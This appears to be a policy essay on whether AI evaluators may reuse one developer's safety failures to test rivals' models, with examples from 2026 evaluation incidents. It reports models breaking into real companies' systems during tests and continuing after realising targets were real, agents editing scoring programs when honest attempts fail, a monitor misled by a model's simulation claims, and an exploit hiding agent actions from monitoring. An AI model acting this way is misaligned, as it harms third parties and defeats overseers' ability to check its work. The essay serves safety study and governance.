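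Finally, the evaluator could give every developer the same set of tests. B would then have no reason to think that anyone had chosen a test specifically for it, and the results would be easier to compare. But the set would also go to A, and it would have to suit every developer's systems, so the evaluator couldn't use it to follow up a weakness that only B seems likely to have.

### When the test comes back to A

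A can recognise its own failure in a test much more easily than B can guess it. A already knows that the failure happened and that the evaluator saw it, so it only has to decide whether the evaluator could have thought of the test without seeing that failure, not which developer the failure came from. If A's agent cheated only after several honest attempts, and the test seems designed to make honest attempts fail, A will have good reason to think the test came from its failure.

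This alone doesn't show A that the evaluator used A's failure to test other developers' models. The evaluator may have written the test to check whether A's repair had worked, which is an ordinary service to A. But if the evaluator has announced that every developer gets the same tests, A can infer that its rivals got this one too. So using a common set protects A from its rivals but makes A more likely to find out what the evaluator did. It also makes A look better, because A has already had a chance to fix the problem. If the evaluator publishes the results and only A has a perfect score on that test, B has another clue to where the test came from.

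Leaving the test out of A's set could also reveal A as its source. In its advice on easy mistakes, METR similarly warns staff that confirming they don't have access to something "reveals information by exclusion". If a published table has results for B, C and D and a blank for A, readers will want to know why.

Denials are just as risky. Suppose B asks whether the specific test came from C or D, and the evaluator truthfully answers no. B can rule both out, and the probability that A was the source rises from 62.5% to about 74%. If the evaluator then refuses to answer the same question about A, B can reasonably take the refusal as a yes. The evaluator therefore has to refuse all such questions, including those whose honest answer would do no harm. METR gives its staff standard responses to sensitive questions, which should help them to answer consistently. An evaluator that invented a test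 independently can't say so either, because its silence about other tests would then suggest that they came from a developer.

### Keeping tests secret from the developers who take them

Evaluators also withhold details to stop developers from training on their tests. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, said it kept its methods confidential because of the risk of manipulation. The Canadian AI Safety Institute points out that a developer can use published questions to generate similar ones and train on those instead. It concludes that evaluators can substantially reduce the risk only by holding back a large share of each test set.

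Anthropic may have benefited from knowing the format of ARC Prize's latest test, ARC-AGI-3, a collection of interactive puzzle games. Claude Opus 5 set a new high score on it in July 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, Opus 5 was only statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. The difference between the two results is suggestive, but it doesn't show that Anthropic trained on the test, and Witness may measure something different.

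The same thing could happen with the database test. If B kept the inputs and trained on them, its agent might learn to leave the checking program alone in database tasks but still edit scorers everywhere else. It would pass the next time without being any more honest. B would also have unknowingly trained its model on a lesson from A's failure. Training on a broad range of similar tasks might stop the agent from editing scorers at all, which would be good for B's users, but the evaluator would need a test B had never seen to find out whether it had.

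So when an evaluator refuses to describe a test, B can't tell whether it is protecting the test, another developer or both.

But the evaluator also has to keep replacing tests that developers may have seen, as ARC Prize does with a new version roughly every year. If each replacement comes from the same lesson, each gives B another clue. In the example, the probability that A is the source is about 17% after one generalised test. If the likelihoods were the same for every new test, and the tests were independent given the source, a second test would raise it to about 26% and a third to about 37%. Tests by the same evaluator are seldom that independent, so the real increase would probably be smaller.

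## How far a lesson can spread this way

A test built from developer A's failure helps developer B only if B's system has the same flaw and B repairs it, however well the evaluator hides where the test came from. First, the evaluator has to see the failure at A and build a test from it. People who know the test then have to examine B's system with enough access and time. The test has to expose the flaw, and B has to repair its cause, which may lie deeper than the one case the test caught.

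Nobody has measured how often each step succeeds, but invented figures illustrate how a lesson can usually fail to spread even when every step has at least a 50% chance of success. Suppose the evaluator has seen A's failure and B's system has the same flaw. The evaluator has a 50% chance of building a test, people who know the test have a 50% chance of getting to examine B's system properly, the test has a 60% chance of exposing the flaw, and B has a 50% chance of repairing the cause. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the chance of a repair is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 7.5%. If the evaluator had only a 50% chance of seeing A's failure, the chance of a repair would be about 4%.

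### From seeing a failure to repairing one

An evaluator can have a failure in its records without noticing it. Irregular, the cybersecurity evaluator, built the tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in 2026. The earliest incident was in January, but neither Irregular nor Anthropic noticed anything until Anthropic searched its records in late July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Someone reading 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one.

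Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that the trouble usually started hundreds of turns into a run. Monitoring software helped little because it flags most of a model's legitimate actions in a hacking exercise.

Building a test is probably easier than noticing the failure. Anthropic turned the Hugging Face attack into a working simulation within weeks, so skill is not the main obstacle. An evaluator might still decide not to build a test because its contract forbids using the failure this way, or because it doubts that artificial tests are worth much. The 50% figure is a guess, since there is no public case to base it on.

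Evaluators often have little time at the next step. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations on several models, though some evaluators get much longer. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked developers about the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before a release. OpenAI reported two to three weeks, Google DeepMind three to five, and xAI more than five. Most evaluators presumably had less, since those are maximums. An information barrier may also keep the people who know about A's failure away from B, and a ban on working at two developers would do so by design.

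Whether a test then exposes the flaw depends on how closely B's version resembles A's. Anthropic found no problems in eight Claude models when it closely copied the Hugging Face attack, but it found many with looser scenarios. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied a related problem by training small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model's internals each probe could access, how many queries it could make and how large it was.

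One task tested whether the probes could detect a developer answering an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's internal calculations was decisive. Another tested whether they could detect when a language model was lying. Access to one internal layer helped a great deal, and access to more layers added little. On kinds of lies that were not in the probes' training data, more access did not always help, but larger probes still did better.

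An evaluator at B is in much the same position, since it has learned from A's failure and has to recognise B's. Access deep enough to find the original failure may not be enough to find a variant. Goyal and colleagues tested four openly available language models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, so their results are a poor guide to the exact odds for a frontier system.

The repair can fail even when the developer has all the evidence. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. It had changed its mind by September, after rerunning Claude Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its attack with the record edited to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness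 and biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way lets it continue. A developer that stopped at the July diagnosis might have closed the internet connection and done much less about the model.

Anthropic then searched its training data and its models back to the Claude 4 series for the origin of the biased reasoning, but found no definitive root cause. The behaviour has nevertheless become rarer in its newer models, perhaps because of extra alignment training. So a developer can sometimes reduce a fault without knowing its cause, but it can't be confident that the fault won't come back.

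### Who tests whose models

For most pairs of developers, the third step cannot happen because no evaluator works with both. The Institute's survey covered one model from each of eight developers.

| Developer and model | Outside evaluators named |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | SecureBio, Irregular (then called Pattern Labs), METR, Apollo Research, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, CAISI, UK AISI, Microsoft's AI Red Team |
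| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI, Apollo Research |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Several, but it names none |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Says it commissioned tests, but names nobody |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |
| Meta, Llama 4 | None mentioned |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None mentioned |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned |

The eight developers in this list make 28 pairs, but only OpenAI and Anthropic have a named evaluator in common. UK AISI tested GPT-5 for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, but tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment, so a lesson from one test would have had to be applied to a different subject, and perhaps by a different team. Apollo Research looked for deception in both models, so it was the evaluator best placed to use what it learned from one in testing the other.

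Coverage grew in 2026. METR's joint exercise included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Irregular works with the same four. At least six pairs of developers therefore share an evaluator, though METR and Irregular connect the same six.

Outsiders can still test a developer's models without an agreement, as METR did with DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen models. But the developer benefits only if the evaluator publishes the result or sends it to the developer. A developer that no shared evaluator examines gains nothing from silent carrying, even if its system has the same flaw the evaluator saw at A. It could have learned of the flaw from a public warning.

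### The weakest step, and adding more evaluators

With the invented figures, a perfect test would raise the chance of a repair from 7.5% to 12.5%. Making any one of the other three steps certain would double it to 15%. Improving the least likely step can always raise the total most, and in practice that step is probably getting the right people into B with enough access and time. If its chance were 10% instead of 50%, the total would fall to 1.5%, and making the other three steps certain would raise it only to 10%.

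More evaluators would help. If three had seen A's failure and worked independently, the chance that at least one led B to a repair would be 1 − 0.925³, or about 21%. It would take nine to make a repair more likely than not.

But three evaluators examining the same company are hardly independent. B decides how long they all get before a release, and the same people at B decide what to do about their findings. Suppose B gives either all three enough access or none of them, and either repairs the cause of whatever they find or doesn't. Each evaluator still has a separate 30% chance (0.5 × 0.6) of building a test that would expose the flaw, so the chance that at least one does is about 66%. Multiplying that by 0.5 for access and 0.5 for repair gives about 16%.

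The evaluators also read the same papers and hire from the same small field, so their tests are likely to have similar blind spots. If they all succeeded or failed together, three evaluators would be no better than one, and the figure would return to 7.5%.

There may not be three evaluators anyway. The Institute lists three groups that tested GPT-5 for cybersecurity: Irregular, CAISI and UK AISI. Only Irregular is private. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes it as a startup that top AI labs trust to evaluate their frontier systems.

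### Which failures travel

Evaluators can most easily carry over knowledge of behaviour that is visible in what a model writes and does, such as editing a scorer or attacking a system after noticing that it belongs to a real company. To test another developer's agent for the same behaviour, they can recreate the situation in which it occurred, run the agent and read the transcript. They don't need to know how the developer trained the agent or who works there. Rival developers' models often share such habits, so a test for one habit is worth trying on almost any developer's models.

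Lessons about faults in training are hard to apply to another developer's models. Different rewards may lead two agents to cheat in the same way, and a test of B's agent shows the cheating but not the reward behind it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses reward hacking, difficult tasks without a safe exit, and the coverage of safeguards in internal evaluations as partial explanations for the attack. An outsider who can query B's model could test for reward hacking. Somebody would have to examine B's internal practices to find out whether B also trains its agents on tasks with no safe exit or leaves some of its evaluations unmonitored.

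Staffing is even harder to test from outside. Flags from A's monitor might have gone unread for a month because the team was too small. To check for the same problem at B, the evaluator could give B's agent every opportunity to lie and still not learn whether anyone reads the flags from B's monitor. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an "abstraction error", a wrong conclusion people reach by treating one part of a system as the whole.

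An embedded evaluator can carry more. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and the models' alignment, all of which they consider hard to examine properly without employee-like access. One lesson worth carrying comes from Anthropic's investigation, which found that one set of its monitors, which read a model's chain of thought after the fact, would have missed Mythos 5's attack because the model's claim to be in a simulation misled them. Under its new agreement with OpenAI, METR could look for the same weakness in OpenAI's monitors, which an evaluator that can only query the models could not do.

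### What B learns from passing

If B's agent fails the test, B at least has a transcript to work from, but B learns very little from a pass. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that its agent edits scorers, and knows that the test, run properly, would expose this 60% of the time. A pass should lower B's estimate to about 15%. But B usually can't tell whether the evaluator had the access and time to run the test properly. If B thinks there is a 50% chance that it did, a pass should lower B's estimate only to about 23%.

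Even this requires B to know what the test was for. An evaluator hiding A's failure may report only that it found no serious problems, without saying which problems it looked for. B would also have no reason to search its own training logs, which it might do after a direct warning.

A passing result also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes its models and the software around them. If B understood the test, it could repeat it after each change, but only the evaluator can repeat a secret test, so B has to wait for the evaluator to return.

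### The Irregular incidents

In an unusually clear example from 2026, a fault in an evaluator's own tests reached several developers who shared that evaluator.

Irregular had designed an exercise in which a model plays a malicious employee trying to get into a fictional company's database. The instructions gave the company's name and the internal addresses of the target. Irregular normally checks that such names don't belong to anyone, but it missed a little-known website with the same name. The test machines also had an open connection to the internet. The models stayed inside the simulation in nearly all the runs, but in a few they found the real site and broke into it.

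Anthropic confirmed Irregular's involvement when it disclosed its first three incidents. In the most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini got into one company's service by guessing passwords and into two others with credentials it found in public repositories. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a weakness in an outside service. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) cites a person familiar with the matter who said OpenAI's models had been undergoing the same Irregular evaluation as Anthropic's.

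| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems, which Anthropic discovers only in August |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic finds in July |
| May | Gemini breaks into three companies' systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the separate Hugging Face attack |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its records, halts its cyber evaluations and finds three incidents |
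| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular |
| Late July | Irregular notifies the other developers |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account and names Irregular |
| 4 August | OpenAI discloses its own incident in an Irregular test |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms its three incidents |

The companies disagree somewhat about the cause. Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario and considers the later disclosures further instances of it. But Anthropic's first three incidents involved three different scenarios, and the matching name explains only one of them. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. All three incidents involved an open internet connection.

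Anthropic attributes that connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and a source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. An evaluator would have been very unlikely to discover such a misunderstanding by testing a model.

The fault therefore went unnoticed for about six months, from January to late July, and affected at least Anthropic and Google in that time. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) gives the dates when OpenAI and Meta disclosed their incidents, but not the dates of the breaches.

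Once the fault was known, the warning spread much faster than the fault had. Anthropic told Irregular, the shared contractor, on 27 July, and Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers before the end of the month. Meta has confirmed that it learned of its incident from Irregular. Irregular spread the fault before it spread a warning, but there is no sign that it knew of the fault before Anthropic told it.

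The fault also needed far fewer conditions to spread than a lesson does. A developer only had to run Irregular's test often enough. Irregular puts the rate of incidents below 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a developer would have about a 39% chance of at least one incident in 5,000 independent runs, and about an 86% chance in 20,000.

The warnings that mattered here were all explicit. OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its records, and it found its first three incidents within three days of that account. Irregular then told its other clients directly. If Irregular had instead quietly tested their models for a willingness to attack real companies, it might have learned something about the models, but the clients would not have known to check their old transcripts or contact the companies their models had broken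 into.

Google had known about its own case since the end of July but said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked in September, as News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports. Google considered disclosure unnecessary because nobody had come to harm. Anthropic had already warned everyone about the open connection by then, so Google's silence probably did little to prolong the danger. But for about seven weeks outsiders couldn't compare how the models had behaved. Gemini stopped each time it realised a system was real, according to Google, whereas Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on.

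A public warning doesn't reach everyone in time. UK AISI's agents began targeting real people and organisations on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed that agents had broken out of a closed environment. UK AISI's test was deliberately open to the internet, so it may not have been obvious that the same lesson applied.

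## Whether evaluators should be allowed to carry lessons, and on what terms

An evaluator that knows about a secret failure in developer A's model may be the only party able to look for the same failure in developer B's model before B's users run into it. If its contract with A bars it from using that knowledge, it has to give B a worse test than it could. Whether the contract should allow more depends partly on who would gain or lose, and partly on how developers would behave if they knew that evaluators could use one developer's failures to test another's models.

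### What the public gains and the source developer loses

Much of the harm from a confidentiality agreement between a developer and an evaluator can fall on people who never signed it. Suppose developer A discovers that its coding agent edits the program that scores its work when legitimate attempts fail, and trains this behavior out before release. Developer B's agent does the same thing, and a hospital is about to use it to correct patient records. If A's finding stays secret, the hospital's patients face a risk they never agreed to and gain nothing from the secrecy.

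Developer A loses little if the evaluator tests developer B's agent for the same failure without naming A. B learns nothing about A's training methods or plans from a test that leaves a checking program open to editing, and B still has to devise its own fix. A does lose an advantage, because B's agent would otherwise have kept cheating, but A would find it hard to defend that advantage in public because it depends on B's customers getting false reports.

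The claim that developer A loses little is much stronger when the evaluator uses a generalised test than when it closely copies A's scenario, because developer B might guess the source of a close copy.

Evaluators also can't unlearn what they have seen. A researcher who has read A's transcripts will probably notice an edited scorer sooner at B, whatever she has promised. If she were banned from using anything she learned at A, she couldn't tell whether she was complying. If she tried too hard to comply, she might avoid checking for edited scorers at all, and B would get a worse test than if she had never worked at A. She could refuse to work on B's model, but few people could replace her.

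This argument applies to the closer attention she can't help paying, but not to her decision to rebuild A's speed-up task and run it 500 times on B's agent. She has to justify that test by its benefit to the public.

### Promises, rivals and unchecked lessons

If the contract limits the use of A's information to A's own engagement, an evaluator that builds B's test from A's failure may be breaking its word, however good its reasons. Preventing serious harm can outweigh a commercial promise, but an evaluator that believes people are in danger should warn B or the authorities rather than quietly add a test and hope that B's agent fails it. For ordinary failures, the promise is a good reason to keep to the existing contract. It doesn't determine what later contracts should allow, and the evaluator can ask for different terms before it signs one.

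A might also complain that it is doing its rivals' safety work for them. The developer that looks hardest for its own failures and discusses them most openly benefits least from the exchange. Suppose there are five developers, and each lesson that one of them shares has a 7.5% chance of leading to a repair at each of the others, the invented figure worked out earlier for a rival with the same flaw. If A shares ten failures and the other four share two each, A's rivals gain a total of 10 × 4 × 0.075 = 3 repairs on average from A's lessons, while A gains 8 × 0.075 = 0.6 from theirs.

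That is unfair to A, though A still gets to repair its own ten failures first and keeps the results of any failed repairs. The evaluator could make the exchange fairer by carrying lessons only to developers that let it carry theirs. But users of products from developers that refuse would lose some protection because of a choice they didn't make.

A also can't correct a lesson if it doesn't know the evaluator has drawn one. Anthropic, for instance, changed its explanation of its models' break-ins between July and September 2026. An evaluator that had carried the July explanation to another company might have checked the internet connections without examining the model closely enough. B could confirm what its own agent did, but it couldn't tell whether the evaluator had picked the right thing to test. When an evaluator has only a few days, a badly chosen test leaves less time for a better one.

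This is mainly an objection to silence. If A knew that a lesson was going to other developers, its engineers could correct it first.

### The price in candour

The most serious objection to letting evaluators carry lessons between developers is that developers may show them less. Much of what an evaluator learns comes from incident logs, internal models and conversations that a developer could withhold.

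This example uses invented numbers to show how large a drop in sharing by developers would cancel the benefit of carrying lessons. Suppose a lesson is worth 1 at the developer where it was learned and has a 0.075 probability of reaching each of four others, where it is worth the same. Carrying then adds 4 × 0.075 = 0.3 to the expected value of each failure a developer shares, raising it from 1 to 1.3. If developers respond by sharing about 23% fewer failures (0.3 / 1.3), the gain is gone. Any larger drop leaves the public worse off than if evaluators had carried nothing.

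The 23% depends on several assumptions, including that all four other developers have the flaw.

| Assumption | Value at the source | Added by carrying | Drop in sharing that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four other developers have the flaw | 1 | 0.3 | 23% |
| Only two of the four have it | 1 | 0.15 | 13% |
| All four have it, but the right people have a 10% chance of proper access instead of 50% | 1 | 0.06 | 6% |
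| All four have it, and the source would have repaired half of its failures without an evaluator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 38% |

If evaluators rarely get proper access to the other developers, even a small loss of candour is enough to make carrying lessons do more harm than good. But if developers would fix many of their failures anyway, they could become much more secretive before carrying lessons left the public worse off.

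Developers also can't hide the failures that an evaluator finds through its own tests. If those are half of the failures it learns about, developers would have to withhold about 46% of the ones they now volunteer to reduce the total by 23%. They could still give the evaluator less access or less time, which would reduce how many it finds itself.

Developers react to what they think evaluators do, and they may be wrong. If evaluators carry lessons in secret and nobody suspects it, developers have no reason to share less. But A may recognise its own failure in a test that comes back to it, and every developer would then wonder what else evaluators had carried. Suspicion can also reduce candour when evaluators have carried nothing, and the public then loses from the reduced candour without gaining from any carried lessons. Clear permission for a limited kind of carrying might reduce candour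 less than a vague ban that nobody quite believes.

The available evidence suggests evaluators take the danger seriously. METR and Redwood Research told Reuters that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced how they drafted and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

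Evaluators can also gain a great deal of access by agreeing to secrecy. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR evidence and then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic had let METR see this information even though METR also works with OpenAI. It would presumably have been more careful if METR had been free to use whatever it learned. The assessment covered how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and information about that is much more useful to a competitor than a sentence about edited scorers.

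### The dispute of October 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating with outside evaluators and worried that evaluation staff embedded in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. People who spoke to Reuters said the measures under discussion included having the developer's employees watch embedded teams as they worked, and preventing evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

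In the parallel dispute over publication, Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. One person said that by 8 October the talks with Anthropic seemed to have moved on.

Charnock and colleagues discuss a longer list of protections, including logs of what evaluators do, lawyers who review their notes, and cooling-off periods before evaluators can join a competitor. They argue that with strong enough restrictions, an embedded evaluator might in some respects pose less risk than an employee, who may be able to go straight to a rival.

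These protections don't separate commercial secrets from safety lessons. Charnock and colleagues think competitors could benefit from tacit knowledge, including how engineers understand weaknesses in existing systems, which is knowledge of failures or close to it. A lawyer who reviews an evaluator's notes for trade secrets may well strike out the account of how a monitor failed. An observer in the room may discourage employees from mentioning the failure, though the observer can't remove what the evaluator remembers.

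A ban on simultaneous work would do much more to stop lessons from spreading. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, so under such a ban an evaluator working at A could never work at B. Each developer would need its own evaluator, and METR would have had to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

The ban would do less damage if it applied only to individuals. METR could then send different people to each company and share an agreed list of lessons between the teams. METR's agreements with both companies suggest that neither insisted on barring the whole organisation from working with its rival. But Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of a research team, so it could presumably turn down a researcher who had just evaluated Anthropic's models.

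A cooling-off period delays the lesson. If it lasted a year and covered work at a competitor's offices as well as employment there, B might release several models with the same flaw before the researcher could examine any of them. The US banking rule that Charnock and colleagues cite as a precedent bars certain senior examiners from accepting paid work from a bank they supervised for one year. It has a different purpose, which is to keep examiners from going easy on a future employer, and it lets them examine another bank immediately.

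Evaluators had already set out their own demands in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of 18 September 2026. More than 100 signatories asked for narrower non-disclosure agreements, redaction limited in time and purpose, and protection from retaliation, including lawsuits. They also wanted developers to embed several evaluation organisations. By October, more than 200 researchers had signed.

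The letter's five conditions don't cover whether an evaluator may use what it learns at one company when it tests another. Narrower non-disclosure agreements would make this easier. But the signatories also want evaluators to be open about their methods and disclose conflicts of interest, and an evaluator that used such lessons without saying so would struggle to meet those standards.

On 14 October, Reuters reported, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR had some of these terms at Anthropic the following month, when it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended heavily on the missing information. These terms let readers judge METR's work on Anthropic, but they don't permit METR to use the missing information at OpenAI.

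### Three dismissals at OpenAI

During these negotiations, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In a 1 October statement quoted in AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, the company said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". According to AFP, the violations included work involving an outside evaluator.

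Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He believes the real reason was his warnings that developers are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

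Balesni's work was close to carrying safety lessons openly. He was working across companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI rejects their account. In its 9 October statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

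An outsider can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published what the three shared, with whom or under which policy. There is also no public evidence that anything they shared reached a competitor or influenced a test. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, the episode may reduce candour, because engineers who don't know what they are allowed to share will probably tell METR less than OpenAI's contracts allow.

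Anthropic has drawn that line more clearly, at least in public. Its employees can share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, apart from a few excluded categories, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). A contract that let evaluators carry safety lessons to other developers would need a similar rule for the people whose conversations supply many of those lessons.

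### Bank supervisors and drug regulators

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison supports letting evaluators carry lessons from one developer to another, because bank supervisors routinely look for the same weakness at several banks.

European law appears to let bank supervisors carry lessons from one bank to another, within limits. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013, supervisors can generally disclose confidential information only in a summary or aggregate form that doesn't identify individual banks. They can use it only in the course of their duties, for listed purposes such as monitoring how banks conduct their business. The directive doesn't appear to restrict that use to the bank that supplied the information, so a supervisor who finds a badly designed control at one bank could check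 for it at the next.

American supervisors also publish what they learn from such comparisons. In 2013 the US Federal Reserve described stronger and weaker practices it had seen in large banks' capital planning, without naming the banks. A bank that no examiner had criticised could read the account and check its own planning. An AI evaluator that collected failures from several developers could publish a similar account, although it is easier to guess which of five developers had a failure than which of dozens of banks did.

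Drug regulators face an even more similar problem, because they hold one company's confidential trial results while questioning a competitor. In the United States, a person who obtains a company's trade secrets through the drug-approval process can't reveal them to outsiders or use them for personal advantage. The regulator can still act on a danger it has seen elsewhere. In December 2010, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped trials of an experimental painkiller made by Regeneron. The FDA told Regeneron that a patient in another company's trials of the same type of drug had suffered a serious joint problem, and that all drugs of this type might cause it. Regeneron reported this to its investors without naming the other company.

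As well as applying the lesson, the FDA told Regeneron what the danger was and that the evidence came from a competitor, so Regeneron could look for the same problem in its own patients.

Drug law also distinguishes between warning a rival about a danger and saving it money. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a generic copy of a new drug usually can't rely on the original maker's trial results for the first five years after the drug is approved. During that time, the regulator can still use knowledge of a hazard to protect patients. An equivalent rule for AI would let an evaluator ask B about a failure it saw at A, but would not let it tell B which of A's repairs worked.

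Banks and drug companies can't dismiss their regulators, so neither comparison settles the matter. AI developers choose their evaluators and can end the relationship, so an evaluator has to worry about candour more than the FDA does. Government evaluators such as UK AISI are in a similar position when their agreements with developers are voluntary.

### What AI laws cover

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires public authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, in a way that protects trade secrets. Authorities can request only data strictly necessary to assess risks and exercise their powers, and must delete it when they no longer need it for its original purpose. But the article does not affect their rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings.

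An official could delete A's transcripts and still remember what happened in them, so the duty to delete does little to remove a one-sentence lesson. The provision for warnings is more useful because it shows that legislators saw confidentiality and safety warnings as compatible. But it's doubtful whether an evaluator that A hires under a private contract counts as someone involved in applying the Act. Even if it does, Article 78 would not clearly release it from a stricter promise to A.

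Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year and to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. These requirements don't cover what an auditor may do with knowledge from one developer when it audits another. They will probably make that question come up more often, because a few qualified firms may end up auditing most of the developers.

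California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A developer could then report an auditor it thought had misused its secrets. The state would still need to decide whether using a safety lesson to test another company's model counts as misconduct.

### Terms that developers could agree to

The simplest alternative is to ask A for its consent. METR's first joint risk report shows that this can work among competitors. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn partway through for any reason, and each could redact or anonymise its own non-public information. METR sent them a draft a week before publication but did not ask for their approval. However, the redactions removed some interesting supporting detail, and METR mentioned them only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

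Consent is much harder to get for a single embarrassing failure. A can refuse, or take so long to answer that B releases its model first. Asking A for permission to use the lesson at B can also breach B's confidence by revealing that the evaluator is working there. The evaluator could avoid this by asking for general permission before it starts work at A. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI contains a useful idea for handling refusals. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. An evaluator could similarly report how often developers had refused to let it use a lesson.

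A contract clause could give the evaluator general permission to reuse de-identified safety lessons. The evaluator could use what it learned about how A's system failed, and under what conditions, to design and interpret safety tests of other systems. It couldn't reveal the source, or use what it knew about A's model architecture, training methods, unreleased products or attempted repairs. A might get ten working days to object that a lesson's wording identified it or revealed commercial information, but it couldn't object because the lesson was unflattering.

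Such a clause would cover both the database test and the test for the wider class of behaviour. The speed-up task would probably fail the review, because its details point to A. The evaluator would need to write each lesson down. A's engineers could then correct it, and a trusted reviewer could later check how the evaluator used it. But courts can sometimes demand written records. Charnock and colleagues mention a US court that ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. According to ITPro, California is already suing OpenAI over what the state's attorney general counts as 80 incidents. A developer may therefore not want another organisation to keep a list of its failures.

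A residuals clause limited to safety testing needs no list, because it covers only what researchers remember. It also doesn't require them to promise to forget, which nobody can do. But it's nearly impossible to police, because neither A nor a reviewer could check what a researcher remembered or whether she remembered it correctly, and one with a good memory could carry much more than a colleague. The written clause seems better suited to deliberate test design, and the residuals clause to the closer attention that researchers can't help giving to failures they've seen before.

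Another option is to disclose the failure after a delay, once A has had time to repair it. Software security already works roughly like this. Under OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, outside researchers keep a flaw secret until the company authorises its release, which it aims to do within 90 days. METR and Redwood finished their pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring on 11 August 2026, so a 90-day limit starting then would have ended on 9 November. They had found an exploit that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, although Soni and Mehraj report that they had not verified the repairs. After the repairs, OpenAI would have had less reason to withhold the details from companies with similar monitors.

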